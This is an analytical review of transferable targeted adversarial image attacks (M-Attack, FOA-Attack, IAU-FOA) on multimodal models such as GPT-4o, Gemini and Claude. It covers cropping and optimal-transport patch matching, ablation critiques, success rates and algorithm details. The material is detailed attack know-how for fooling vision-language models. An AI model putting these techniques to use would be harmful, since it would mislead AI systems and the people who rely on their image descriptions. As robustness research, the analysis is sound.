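|A ∪ B| ≥ |A| and |A ∪ B| ≥ |B|

A ∩ B is the area the crops share, A ∪ B is the area they cover together, and the vertical bars stand for size. The second line is true of any two crops, even identical ones, because together they are never smaller than either one alone. It would need ">" signs to express the intended requirement that each crop add new area, which means that neither crop may lie entirely inside the other.

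For square crops the geometry is simple. Let W be the width of the image and s the crop's share of its area. The crop's width is then w = W√s. Two crops of this size are furthest apart when they sit in opposite corners, where they share a square of width

2w − W = W(2√s − 1)

With W = 224 and s = 0.5, each crop is about 158 pixels wide, so any two share at least 92 × 92 pixels, or about a third of each crop. Usually they share much more. In the five-round example above, the first crop started at (30, 40) and the second at (5, 12). These starting points are 25 pixels apart in one direction and 28 in the other, so the crops share 133 × 130 pixels, or 69% of each crop, and the other 31% of the second crop is new.

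At s = 0.25, each crop is half as wide as the image, so two crops are no longer guaranteed to overlap. Smaller crops may not overlap at all, and two crops with a tenth of the image's area, 71 pixels wide, don't overlap about half the time.

M-Attack also varies the proportions of its crops, which weakens the guarantee that two crops will overlap. A half-area crop with proportions of 3 to 4 is only 137 pixels wide, so two may share only a strip 50 pixels wide. With proportions of 1 to 2, a half-area crop is 112 pixels wide, and two can lie side by side without overlapping.

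The two conditions fit the crop-scale results only loosely. Among square crops in the range [0.1, 0.4], only about one pair in twenty fails to overlap, because most crops are larger than a tenth of the area and most don't sit at opposite edges. Such rare misses seem unlikely to explain a drop from 95% to 57% on GPT-4o. M-Attack's preferred range often violates the stricter form of the second condition and still does well. For example, a half-area crop lies entirely inside a crop with 90% of the area about two times in three. The idea that crops should be similar but not identical may be right, but the conditions don't predict which sizes work best.

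### Milder crops and fixed sizes

None of the four ranges consists only of very mild crops. The range [0.5, 1.0] mixes them with smaller ones, and the only other setting is no crop at all. A test with source crops covering 90% to 100% of the image area would fill this gap. These crops would be at least 213 pixels wide and could shift by at most 11 pixels, less than the width of a patch in any of M-Attack's surrogates. They would leave out very little of the image but still change which pixels fall into which patch.

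Such a test would also help explain the results for rotation and translation. If very mild source crops worked nearly as well as M-Attack's usual ones, the attack would depend mainly on moving the pixels across the grid. If they worked little better than whole images, the attack would need to leave out larger parts of the source, as Li and colleagues believe.

The size and position of the crops also vary together in all four ranges. To separate their effects, one could fix every crop at 158 × 158 pixels and vary only its position, or centre every crop and vary only its size. Centred crops would be enlarged by different amounts from round to round but would always leave out the margins, so they would show whether the attack needs to work on different parts of the image.

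### Why the perturbation gathers in the middle

Square crops that cover at least half the image always include its central 92 × 92 pixels, which make up 17% of the image. Changes build up in the middle because these pixels change in all 300 rounds.

Li and colleagues point to this overlap when they explain the method, although their abstract describes the build-up as a focus on meaningful areas. Random crops alone can't produce such a focus.

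The image's content could still indirectly affect how much each region changes. Each step ignores the size of the gradient, so a region doesn't change more just because the encoder is more sensitive to it. But its total change is larger if its gradients point the same way in many different crops, which might happen more often on a face or a dog than on an empty sky.

Attacking photographs with the subject far from the centre would separate the two explanations. If the changes still gathered in the middle, geometry would be the cause, but if they moved with the subject, content would matter. A quicker check, which needs no new attack, would be to divide the size of each pixel's final change by the number of rounds in which a crop covered it. This would correct only roughly for coverage, since changes in opposite directions cancel and the perturbation budget caps the total. But if meaningful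 regions still stood out, coverage alone could not explain the pattern.

Wrap-around crops would remove the bias. A crop that runs past the right edge would continue at the left edge, and one that runs past the bottom would continue at the top. Half-area crops would then cover every pixel in half of all rounds, wherever it is. Comparing success rates with and without wrap-around would also show whether emphasizing the middle helps the attack. However, many crops would contain a visible seam where opposite edges meet, which might weaken the attack for reasons unrelated to the bias.

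Some evidence suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a prominent object in the source image. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack on overhead photographs and chest X-rays, with the same target images as before. It succeeded on 93% of the overhead photographs against GPT-4o, 91% against Gemini 2.5 and 48% against Claude 3.7. For the X-rays, the rates were 92%, 96% and 31%. Li and colleagues measured 95% on GPT-4o and 37% on Claude 3.7 with ordinary photographs, so the unusual sources made no clear difference. The overhead photographs are better evidence than the X-rays, because a chest X-ray has its subject in the middle.

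## Why does matching crops transfer when matching whole images does not?

Li and colleagues measured the similarity between the whole altered image and the whole target in the surrogates' embedding space. Whole-image matching scored higher than either form of crop matching, but it had the lowest success rate on the closed models. Crop matching therefore doesn't transfer better because it brings the altered image closer to the target on the surrogates.

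### Higher similarity, lower success

Whole-image matching produces the highest embedding similarity but does not succeed most often on other models, so a closer embedding does not necessarily mean better transfer. Its similarity is highest because it optimizes the similarity of whole images directly, while M-Attack optimizes the similarity of crops. The remaining question is why the extra similarity helps so little on other models.

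A second test compares each attack with itself at different perturbation budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the search should get at least as close to the target on the surrogate. When Li and colleagues raised the budget from 4 to 8 and then 16, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 26% to 82% and then 95%. The rate for AttackVLM, which matches whole images, was 2%, 1% and 2%.

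AttackVLM's early experiments showed the same pattern, with matching the image to a sentence giving higher similarity on the surrogate but worse results on the victims. The pattern also appears in untargeted attacks. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on models that match pictures with captions. They tried two objectives that were more elaborate, but these mainly raised success on the surrogate and did little or nothing for transfer. They also dropped the last of the usual three stages, a second round of changes to the caption, because they suspected that it overfits the surrogate. Their simpler attack transferred better than the best earlier one, although it also included two other changes.

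Surrogate similarity still matters to some extent, because a perturbation that doesn't change any surrogate's embedding is unlikely to change a victim's. But whole-image similarity clearly can't rank different attacks. A better measure might be the average similarity over many random crops, or the similarity on an encoder that the attacker leaves out of the search.

Three explanations fit the finding, and more than one may be right.

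### A target in every crop

In whole-image matching, only the full picture has to match the target under the surrogate model. The search can achieve this with many weak signals that add up to the target only in the way this surrogate combines them. With random crops, each crop has to resemble the target on its own. On this view, which is close to that of Li and colleagues, the attack has to put recognisable content in many places, and at several sizes because the crops are enlarged by different amounts. A victim model that relies on different regions than the surrogate does would still pick up some of this content.

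If so, crops of the finished image should resemble the target even on an unfamiliar encoder, and covering part of the image should damage a crop-matched perturbation less than a whole-image one.

The closest test comes from image classifiers. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into 16 blocks. Each round, it picks nine blocks, places each alone on a plain background, and pushes all nine, along with the full image, towards the same target label. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a widely used attack as the baseline, this raised the average success rate on other classifiers from 38.6% to 49.7%. On Google Cloud Vision, successes out of 100 images rose from 6 to 11 with the same baseline attack and from 26 to 47 with a stronger one.

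They also checked whether the blocks help for the expected reason. For each classifier, they mapped the image regions that contribute most to recognising the target label. The surrogate's regions covered 25 to 38% of the victim classifiers' regions with an ordinary attack, and 50 to 65% with blocks. When they started from a plain grey image and aimed for "chickadee", a small bird, the ordinary attack produced one large bird and the block version produced at least four small ones.

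This result is useful because the blocks keep their size and position. Both versions of the attack also resize and pad the image at random, so moving the pixels around can't explain the difference between them, and the gain must come from making each block effective on its own.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compares attention maps and finds that vision encoders similarly give weight to different regions of the same image. LLaVA also relies on different regions while writing its answer than its encoder does alone. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* finds that the regions a ResNet-50 classifier focuses on change considerably with the scale of the image.

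This explanation is harder to apply to M-Attack because its crops are so large. Zeng and colleagues' blocks each cover a sixteenth of the image, while M-Attack's crops cover at least half. Square crops of that size always contain the central 92 × 92 pixels, so a single copy of the target in the middle would appear in every crop. The range of sizes is also narrow, because M-Attack enlarges a square crop by a factor of 1.41 at most. Smaller crops would require more copies, but they lowered the success rate on GPT-4o to 57%. That comparison is not quite fair, since each pixel also changed less often.

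The appearance of the perturbations doesn't settle why matching crops transfers. Li and colleagues see fine details of the target in M-Attack's amplified perturbations, but *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as fragmented or dominated by irregular high-frequency patterns. Appearance can also mislead. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes perturbations that each work on many images and often look like buildings, yet CLIP does not consistently assign the altered images to any one class.

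### How much detail gets through

Li and colleagues believe that fine detail allows a perturbation to transfer. Their success rate can't test this because the judge is instructed to ignore fine details. The keyword measure is stricter. The table gives the share of 100 images for which the victim's description contained at least one, at least half, or all of the target's keywords.

| Victim model | Attack | At least one | At least half | All |
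|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AnyAttack | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | AnyAttack | 46% | 21% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | M-Attack | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack | 25% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 | M-Attack | 31% | 18% | 3% |

With M-Attack, GPT-4o's description included at least one of the target's keywords for 82% of the images, but all the keywords for only 13%. Some of the one-keyword matches are coincidence. AttackVLM scored 8% on the one-keyword measure whether its budget was 4, 8 or 16, so roughly 8% of descriptions probably share a keyword with the target by chance.

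M-Attack's matches are also more complete than AnyAttack's. On GPT-4o, 82 of M-Attack's images matched at least one keyword, and 54 of those (66%) matched at least half. For AnyAttack, it was 20 out of 44 (45%). On Gemini, the shares were 71% for M-Attack and 46% for AnyAttack. Part of the gap may come from coincidental matches, which make up a larger share of AnyAttack's smaller total. On GPT-4o, 13 of M-Attack's 82 images and 4 of AnyAttack's 44 matched every keyword, but that difference is too small to mean much.

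However, keywords such as "kid", "eating" and "cake" describe the gist of a picture rather than its fine detail, and a description that lacks one of them is missing part of the main content. The table therefore supports a more modest claim, that M-Attack transfers more of the gist than AnyAttack does, though in most cases not all of it. Transferring all the keywords is possible, since M-Attack-V2 matched every keyword for 40% of the images on GPT-4o.

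If small crops produced finer detail, they should do relatively well at getting all of an image's keywords into the description. With crops of 10 to 40% of the image's area, GPT-4o's descriptions contained all the keywords for 6% of the images, compared with 13 to 15% for the three ranges that include larger crops. Even among images whose descriptions contained at least one keyword, the share with all of them was no higher for small crops (6 out of 55) than for M-Attack's usual crops (13 out of 82).

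### Patterns tied to one alignment

Cropping may also act as regularisation, which here means stopping the optimisation from exploiting the way the image happens to line up with the surrogate's patch grid. Whole-image matching never changes this alignment, so the search can build up patterns that work only in that alignment. Random crops change it in every round, so the patterns that survive work in many alignments and are more likely to work on another encoder. They don't need to form several copies of the target to do this.

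If this explanation is right, gradients should depend heavily on the alignment, and Zhao and colleagues found that they do. They compared the gradients of two overlapping crops at the pixels the crops shared. Once the shared area fell below 80% of the combined area, the similarity of the gradients dropped below 0.1. The gradients of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that doesn't divide its input into patches, stayed consistent when the crops overlapped a lot. The explanation also fits the finding that rotation and translation gave better results than colour jitter, which leaves every pixel in its patch.

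A second prediction is that shifting the finished image by a few pixels should greatly weaken a whole-image perturbation, even on its own surrogate, but only slightly weaken a crop-matched one. This experiment would take little compute and would be more informative than comparing gradients, because gradients only show the direction of the search, not the image it ends up with.

The use of several surrogates is a problem for this explanation. When Li and colleagues stopped cropping the source, the attack failed on most images even though it still used encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. A pattern had to suit all three grids at once, which should already have made it less likely to depend on any one of them. One could reply that the three grids still lay in the same position every time.

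Transfer between encoders with different patch sizes was weaker only from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches, although Zhao and colleagues report that transfer is hardest whenever patch sizes differ. Perturbations computed on CLIP ViT-B/16 reached an average similarity to the target of 0.53 on another CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, but only 0.37 and 0.27 on two with 32-pixel patches. Perturbations from CLIP ViT-B/32 reached 0.55 and 0.53 on the two 16-pixel models and 0.49 on the other 32-pixel model.

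Alignment with the grid may be one of many quirks that a search can exploit. Wei and colleagues observed that perturbations transfer better if they also work on other images, which suggests that a transferable perturbation depends little on incidental details of its source image. However, this observation is based on comparing only two methods.

Ren and colleagues explain overfitting in terms of flatness. A solution is flat if small changes barely reduce its quality. Whole-image matching may find a narrow peak, where similarity is very high for one exact combination of image and encoder but drops quickly if either changes. Crop matching has to do well on many slightly different inputs, so it would tend to find a lower but broader peak. That would explain why crop matching transfers and whole-image matching does not, although nobody has measured how flat M-Attack's solutions are.

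O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, provides better evidence that overfitting matters. It uses random crops and the same three surrogates as M-Attack, but also applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates in every round without moving pixels or hiding any part of the image. Without dropout, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. So an attack that already uses crops still overfits its surrogates, and reducing this overfitting helps, though crops may help for a different reason.

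Nie and colleagues also suggest that the overfitting happens at the surrogate's last layer, whose output most attacks match. They fed 1,000 pictures to two CLIP encoders and two open multimodal models, and measured how similarly the layers of different models arrange the same pictures. The last layers were not the most similar. Between one of the CLIP encoders and InternVL 3.5, for example, some slightly earlier layers were more similar. A near-perfect match at the last layer may therefore rely partly on features that the victim doesn't have. But the comparison used ordinary photographs, and models that arrange these similarly may still arrange altered ones differently.

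### The victim's own preprocessing

A closed model may resize an image or cut it into tiles before encoding it, in ways the attacker doesn't know. Perhaps a perturbation that still works after random cropping and enlargement also works after this processing, while one made for a single fixed input does not. M-Attack's crops would then serve the same purpose as the simulated camera angles used to make the adversarial 3D-printed turtle, except that the attacker has to guess the transformations.

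If this explanation is right, whole-image matching should work much better on an unfamiliar encoder that receives the picture at exactly the surrogate's input size. The advantage of crop matching should grow as the victim model resizes or tiles the picture more heavily.

This is still a conjecture. Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of preprocessing, JPEG compression and noise removal with an image generator, but neither resizes the picture or cuts it up.

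Tiling is unlikely to be the main factor. The test images are 224 pixels square, so a system that tiles only large images would process them in one piece. In addition, Zeng and colleagues improved transfer between classifiers, which don't tile their input.

Resizing is a more plausible explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the patch grid. If a victim model enlarges a 224-pixel picture to 336 pixels, a 14-pixel patch covers only about 9 pixels of the original. Every patch then has different content from the one the attacker optimised, which is the situation that random crops simulate. An experimenter could test this on an open multimodal model by switching resizing and tiling on and off separately and recording how much each attack weakens.

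### What encoders have in common

All three explanations assume that different encoders respond to the same content in a picture. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, work out when an attack on one network carries over to another. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries, its representation, and computes its output from that:

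f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, although their representations differ. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

A change r made directly to the representation behaves differently. It shifts the first network's output by w · r and the second's by w · (Qr). If Q is a random rotation and r is the best attack on the first network, the second effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its average size, relative to the first, is about

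√( 2 / (πH) )

which is roughly 3% for H = 768.

M-Attack measures its progress in embeddings but changes the input image, so it can work on a victim whose embeddings use completely different coordinates. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 transferred poorly to other models, and suggests this is because the features of different encoders form isolated clusters when plotted together. But two encoders that compute the same function in rotated coordinates could also form separate clusters, and changes to the pixels would transfer perfectly between them. The poor transfer itself, rather than the clusters, is therefore the evidence that the encoders differ in a way that matters.

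The theory can't explain why whole-image matching fails, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every input. Real encoders agree much more on ordinary photographs than on images optimised against one of them. A perturbation that produces high similarity on the surrogate but has no effect on the victim is an example of this disagreement.

Gupta and colleagues also studied images meant to make a multimodal model give harmful answers. These images transferred only between models whose image representations were closely aligned when they entered the language model. M-Attack's success on closed models doesn't contradict this result, because such attacks usually optimise the language model's answer, whereas M-Attack optimises only the output of image encoders. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) gives further evidence that the encoder matters. In its untargeted tests, perturbations transferred well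 among models with CLIP-based encoders but much less between encoder families, although all the models shared the same language model.

### A proposition about transport cost

The appendix of the M-Attack paper offers a mathematical reason for preferring local matching. It describes each image either by one embedding of the whole or by a set of embeddings of its parts. The transport cost W is the lowest average cost of pairing the embeddings of one image with those of the other, where less similar pairs cost more. Under "mild conditions", such as partly shared content, the proposition states that

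W(parts of source, parts of target) ≤ W(whole source, whole target)

Li and colleagues conclude that local matching can align two images at a lower cost and therefore produces more potent perturbations.

The inequality can fail. Suppose the source has a dog in its left half and an empty beach in its right half, and the target has a dog on a beach in both halves. Suppose also that the encoder represents a dog as (1, 0), a beach as (0, 1), and anything with both as (0.71, 0.71), and that the cost is the angle between two embeddings. Both whole images have the embedding (0.71, 0.71), so the global cost is 0°. Each half of the source is 45° away from each half of the target, so the local cost is 45° for any pairing, even though the two images share all their content.

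For one simple kind of encoder, the inequality always runs the other way. Suppose the embedding of a whole image is the average of the embeddings of its parts, and the cost is the straight-line distance. Let a_i be the parts of the source, b_j the parts of the target, ā and b̄ their averages, and γ_ij the share of the total that pairs a_i with b_j. Then

Σ γ_ij ‖a_i − b_j‖ ≥ ‖ Σ γ_ij (a_i − b_j) ‖ = ‖ā − b̄‖

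because the lengths of several vectors add up to at least the length of their sum. The left side is the local cost of any pairing, and the right side is the global cost. Real encoders don't simply average, so either cost may be the lower one in practice. The proof sketch in the appendix arrives at the opposite result by supposing that each part of the source already lies close to a matching part of the target.

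Even a corrected proposition would not explain transfer, because it concerns only how closely embeddings match in the surrogate's embedding space. To conclude that the attack works better on other models, one has to assume that a closer match on the surrogate transfers better, and whole-image matching refutes that assumption. M-Attack also doesn't compute the closest overall pairing, since it draws its crops at random. FOA-Attack, which followed two months later, does compute one.

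## What does optimal-transport matching of patches add?

FOA-Attack keeps M-Attack's random crops, three surrogates and 300 rounds. M-Attack compares only the global embeddings of two crops, while FOA-Attack also compares their patch tokens, after using optimal transport to match parts of the altered image to parts of the target.

Jia and colleagues, who presented the attack at NeurIPS 2025, argue that a single vector for a whole picture leaves out much of the local detail in the patch tokens, and that an attack that matches only this vector overfits its surrogates. Matching patch tokens should also help directly on models such as LLaVA, whose language model uses those tokens.

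### From patch tokens to one loss

In every round, the attacker goes through these steps for each surrogate:

1. The surrogate encodes the altered image and the target. The attacker keeps both global embeddings, X and Y, and all the patch tokens.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts each image's patch tokens into n groups, where n is 3 or 5. It starts with n provisional centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the groups settle. The attacker continues with only the centres, x_1 to x_n for the altered image and y_1 to y_n for the target.
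3. Every pair of centres gets a cost, which is low if the two are similar: C_ab = 1 − CS(x_a, y_b).
4. The attacker looks for the cheapest way to pair the two sets of centres.
5. The total cost of this pairing becomes a second loss, which the attacker adds to the loss for the global embeddings.

Clustering removes repetition, since a photograph of a beach may have fifty patches of nearly identical sky and matching each separately would be of little use. The transport cost also does not depend on where a centre's patches lie, so a dog on the left of one image can pair with a dog on the right of the other.

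Step 4 is an optimal transport problem, which originally meant moving goods from several stores to several customers as cheaply as possible. Each centre of the altered image has a mass of 1/n to send, and each centre of the target has room for 1/n. If π_ab is the mass that goes from x_a to y_b, the attacker wants to

minimise Σ_ab C_ab · π_ab, with Σ_b π_ab = 1/n for every a, Σ_a π_ab = 1/n for every b, and π_ab ≥ 0

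All centres have the same mass, however many patches they represent, so a sky that fills half the picture counts no more than a small dog if each has one centre.

With equal masses, the cheapest plan can always be a one-to-one pairing. There are only 6 of these for three centres and 120 for five, so a computer could simply try them all. Jia and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm instead, which finds a slightly blurred version of the best pairing. The blur has an advantage, because the plan then changes gradually from round to round, whereas an exact pairing can switch abruptly after a tiny change in the costs. The algorithm gives each centre a scaling factor, u_a or v_b, and updates the two sets in turn:

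u_a = (1/n) / Σ_b exp(−C_ab/λ) · v_b

v_b = (1/n) / Σ_a exp(−C_ab/λ) · u_a

π_ab = u_a · exp(−C_ab/λ) · v_b

The parameter λ, here 0.1, controls the blur. A smaller value brings the plan closer to the exact pairing, and a very large value spreads the mass evenly over all pairs. The complete loss for one surrogate is

L = 1 − CS(X, Y) + 0.2 · Σ_ab C_ab · π_ab

The attacker then sums the three surrogates' losses, using weights that change each round, and adjusts the pixels to lower the total.

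As printed, the algorithm takes global embeddings from random crops but patch tokens from the uncropped images. This may be loose notation, since the text does not mention any such difference.

### An example with two centres

Suppose that each image has two centres, with these costs:

| | Target centre 1 | Target centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source centre 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Source centre 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

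With λ = 0.1, the values of exp(−C/λ) are 0.1353 and 0.0003 in the first row, and 0.0009 and 0.0498 in the second. The calculation starts with v_1 = v_2 = 1. The first update gives u_1 = 0.5 / 0.1357 ≈ 3.69 and u_2 = 0.5 / 0.0507 ≈ 9.86, which then give v_1 ≈ 0.985 and v_2 ≈ 1.016. The columns of the plan now add up to 0.5 each, as they should, but the rows add up to 0.492 and 0.508. A few more updates bring the row sums to about 0.5 as well.

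In the final plan, the two cheap pairs have a mass of about 0.497 each and the two expensive ones about 0.003 each. The loss is

0.497 × (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.003 × (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.253

Spreading the mass evenly, with 0.25 on each pair, would give a loss of 0.5. With λ = 1, the two pairs that are already similar would get only 0.311 each, and the loss would be 0.439. The masses also set how strongly the search pulls each pair of centres together, so at λ = 0.1 almost all of the pull acts on those two similar pairs.

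A simpler method would match each source centre with the most similar target centre. If the second row were 0.3 and 0.7, both source centres would most resemble target centre 1. If that centre represented sand and the other a dog, the simpler method would match both source centres to the sand and never add the dog. Transport prevents this because the dog's centre must also receive half the mass. Source centre 2 would send 0.366 to the dog and only 0.134 to the sand, although it resembles the sand more.

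### The lead over M-Attack

Jia and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 image pairs, with a success threshold of 0.5:

| Victim model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% |

With 1,000 images, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, or 3 points at Claude's low rates. FOA-Attack as a whole was therefore better than M-Attack in this test.

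FOA-Attack's relative lead over M-Attack grew as the similarity threshold for success rose. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 94.8% of the images and M-Attack on 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.7 the rates were 57.9% and 38.8%, and at 0.9 they were 11.2% and 4.7%. This is weak evidence that patch matching transfers more detail, because any general rise in similarity scores has its largest relative effect at high thresholds.

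FOA-Attack also does better on the keyword measure. GPT-4o's descriptions contained all of the target's keywords for 27 of 100 images with FOA-Attack and 13 with M-Attack. However, all nine M-Attack figures in this comparison are the same as those Li and colleagues published two months earlier, so Jia and colleagues probably copied them instead of running M-Attack again. The victim models may have changed in the meantime.

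FOA-Attack also led by 11 to 18 points on six open models. If patch matching helped mainly because the language model reads patch tokens, LLaVA should have gained the most, but it gained the least, at 11 to 12 points. LLaVA also had less room to improve, since M-Attack already succeeded against it on two thirds of the images, so its smaller gain doesn't rule out that explanation.

### Does the lead come from the patches?

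Unlike M-Attack, FOA-Attack matches patches, changes the surrogates' weights, and retries with more cluster centres if the first attempt fails. Jia and colleagues tested these three parts in two experiments on 100 images, and the following table combines the results.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 centres only | 76% | 12% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 and then 5 centres (the standard version) | 81% | 16% |
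| FOA-Attack, 3, 5 and 8 centres | 83% | 17% |
| FOA-Attack, 3, 5, 8 and 10 centres | 84% | 18% |
| Standard version without patch matching | 76% | 12% |
| Standard version without global matching | 78% | 14% |
| Standard version with fixed surrogate weights | 79% | 13% |

With 100 images, chance could produce differences of 11 or 12 points. None of the differences on GPT-4o is larger than that, and the gaps on Claude are even smaller. The order is plausible, but a different set of 100 images might well reverse parts of it.

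In a single attempt with 3 centres, FOA-Attack scored 76% and 12%, the same as the version without patch matching. That version has no centres to increase, so it presumably had only one attempt too. If so, the results on these 100 images show no benefit from patch matching within a single attempt, and FOA-Attack's second attempt could account for the whole difference between 76% and 81%.

### How does the attacker know that an attempt failed?

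Jia and colleagues write only that they use more centres if the attack fails. They don't say how to test for failure, and their published algorithm has no step for a second attempt. An attacker could check whether the loss on the surrogate models stayed high, which requires no contact with the victim model, or could send the image to the victim and have a judge score its answer.

Under the second option, FOA-Attack would not quite be a pure transfer attack, because the attacker would pick the better of two images after seeing the victim's answer to the first. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that transfer attacks do not need repeated queries. One query per attempt is still far fewer than the hundreds that a query-based attack needs.

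The run times suggest that the researchers used the victim models' answers. The first pass over the 100 images took 113 minutes, and the next three settings added 104, 98 and 95 minutes. If every image had gone through every setting, the later passes should have taken at least as long as the first, since more centres mean more work. If only the GPT-4o failures had gone through again, the second pass would have covered 24 images and taken about 27 minutes.

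The failures on Claude 3.5 fit the reported times much better. There were 88 after the first setting, 84 after the second and 83 after the third. At 1.13 minutes per image, rerunning them would take 99, 95 and 94 minutes, close to the times reported. This evidence is circumstantial, and the fit may be a coincidence.

Jia and colleagues report no second attempt for M-Attack, and its 90-minute run is consistent with one pass. A second attempt would probably help M-Attack too, because new random crops lead to a different perturbation. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack's second setting succeeded on 5 of the 24 images that had failed. If a second attempt with M-Attack succeeded on the same share of its 27 failures, its success rate would rise from 73% to about 79%, only 2 points below FOA-Attack's.

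Under the same assumption, M-Attack would rise from 60.3% to about 69% on GPT-4o for the 1,000 images. FOA-Attack's reported lead would shrink by more than half, to about 6 points. A fair test would give both attacks two attempts and use the same rule to choose between the results.

### Smaller gaps in later comparisons

Wang and colleagues, whose team includes FOA-Attack's first author, ran both attacks again on 1,000 pairs. On GPT-4o, FOA-Attack succeeded on 71.2% and M-Attack on 68.1%. The gap shrank from 15 points to 3, mainly because M-Attack did better than before. In this and two other 2026 comparisons, including one by Zhao and colleagues, FOA-Attack also led on every newer closed model, by 2 to 8 points. The lead is probably real, since it keeps recurring, but it is much smaller than first reported.

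FOA-Attack is also slower than M-Attack. Wang and colleagues measured 245 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack, and attribute the difference to the transport calculation. However, most of the extra time probably went into second attempts. In the original run times, FOA-Attack took only 26% longer than M-Attack when it used 3 centres alone, but 2.4 times as long in the standard version, which adds a second setting. That is close to the ratio of 2.3 that Wang and colleagues measured.

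Wang and colleagues' own attack, PRAF-Attack, uses patch tokens without any transport. It compares each patch of the altered image with the patch at the same position in the target:

s_p = CS(z_p(altered image), z_p(target))

Here z_p is the token of patch p. The attack raises the average similarity of the best-matching 60% of patches. It does this at several middle layers of the surrogates and also matches the global embedding at the last layer. Leaving out the patch component lowered the average success rate on five victim models from 81.4% to 76.2%, and leaving out the choice of middle layers lowered it to 62.8%.

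The full attack reached 92.5% on GPT-4o and took only 4 seconds longer per image than M-Attack. This shows that an attack can make good use of patch tokens without clusters or a transport plan. It doesn't show that the patch filter is better than transport, because the attack differs from FOA-Attack in too many other ways.

### When a part of the image has no counterpart

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published IAU-FOA, a successor to FOA-Attack. It drops the second attempts and uses 10 centres throughout. Its main change to the matching addresses a weakness of balanced transport, the fixed-mass version described above.

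Balanced transport matches the full mass of every source centre to target centres, even if none of them resembles it. Suppose source centre 1 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the two target centres, while source centre 2 has a similarity of only 0.1 to both. Half of the total mass must still come from centre 2. Jia and colleagues argue that such forced pairs push the perturbation towards accidental similarities within one surrogate, which other encoders are unlikely to share.

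Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed masses with penalties for departing from them. With K centres per image, the attacker solves

minimise Σ_ij P_ij · C_ij + ε Σ_ij P_ij (log P_ij − 1) + Σ_i ρ_i · d(p_i, 1/K) + ρ Σ_j d(q_j, 1/K)

P is the new transport plan, p_i is the mass that leaves source centre i, and q_j is the mass that arrives at target centre j. The term with ε = 0.1 produces the same blur as λ did before. The penalty is

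d(x, y) = x · log(x/y) − x + y

which is zero when x = y and grows as they move apart. The larger ρ is, the closer the masses stay to 1/K. The default is 0.2.

IAU-FOA also adapts the penalty to each source centre. It takes the centre's similarity to its best counterpart in the target, r_i, counting negative values as zero, and sets

ρ_i = ρ · r_i / (average of all r_i)

A centre with a good counterpart must therefore send nearly all its mass, while one without a counterpart may send much less. The attacker then divides the plan by its total mass so that the local loss keeps its weight.

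In the example, centre 1 has a penalty weight of 0.36 and centre 2 has a weight of 0.04. Centre 2 sends 50% of the total mass under balanced transport and about 19% under plain unbalanced transport with ρ = 0.2 for both centres. Under the adaptive version it sends about 6%, so the search concentrates on centre 1.

It is unclear whether adaptive transport should help, because it largely leaves alone the parts of the source that resemble nothing in the target, and those are the parts the perturbation most needs to change. Balanced transport pairs them anyway, which may sometimes be better even if the pairing looks bad at first.

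### What the changes in IAU-FOA contribute

Jia and colleagues compared four kinds of local matching on 100 pairs with three closed models. The average success rate was 70.3% without patch matching, 82.3% with balanced transport, 82.0% with plain unbalanced transport and 86.0% with the adaptive version. Relaxing the mass constraints therefore improved on balanced transport only when the penalties were adaptive.

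They also removed each component in turn and tested the result on six closed models, again with 100 pairs:

| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Balanced instead of adaptive transport | 81.2% |
| Equal surrogate weights | 80.0% |
| No patch matching | 69.2% |
| No visual-invariance augmentation | 67.5% |

The gain of about 4 points from adaptive transport is uncertain, because similar changes occurred for no apparent reason when the researchers varied other settings. With 6, 8 and 10 centres, the average was 82.2%, 79.3% and 85.5%. Raising the number of rounds from 300 to 400 lowered the average to 82.5%, and 500 rounds gave 84.5%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the number of centres and the penalty weight on the same 100 pairs they used for the ablation. That favours the complete version, since they did not tune the reduced versions separately.

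The evidence for patch matching itself is much stronger here than in the original FOA-Attack experiments. Removing it lowered the success rate on all six models, by between 12 and 26 points. IAU-FOA makes no second attempts, so they can't explain the difference.

The effect is likely larger partly because IAU-FOA gives the local loss more weight. It multiplies this loss by 2, giving it two thirds of the total weight, whereas FOA-Attack multiplied it by 0.2, giving it a sixth. Jia and colleagues found in 2025 that weights above 0.2 slightly reduced the success rate, so the best weight apparently depends on the rest of the attack.

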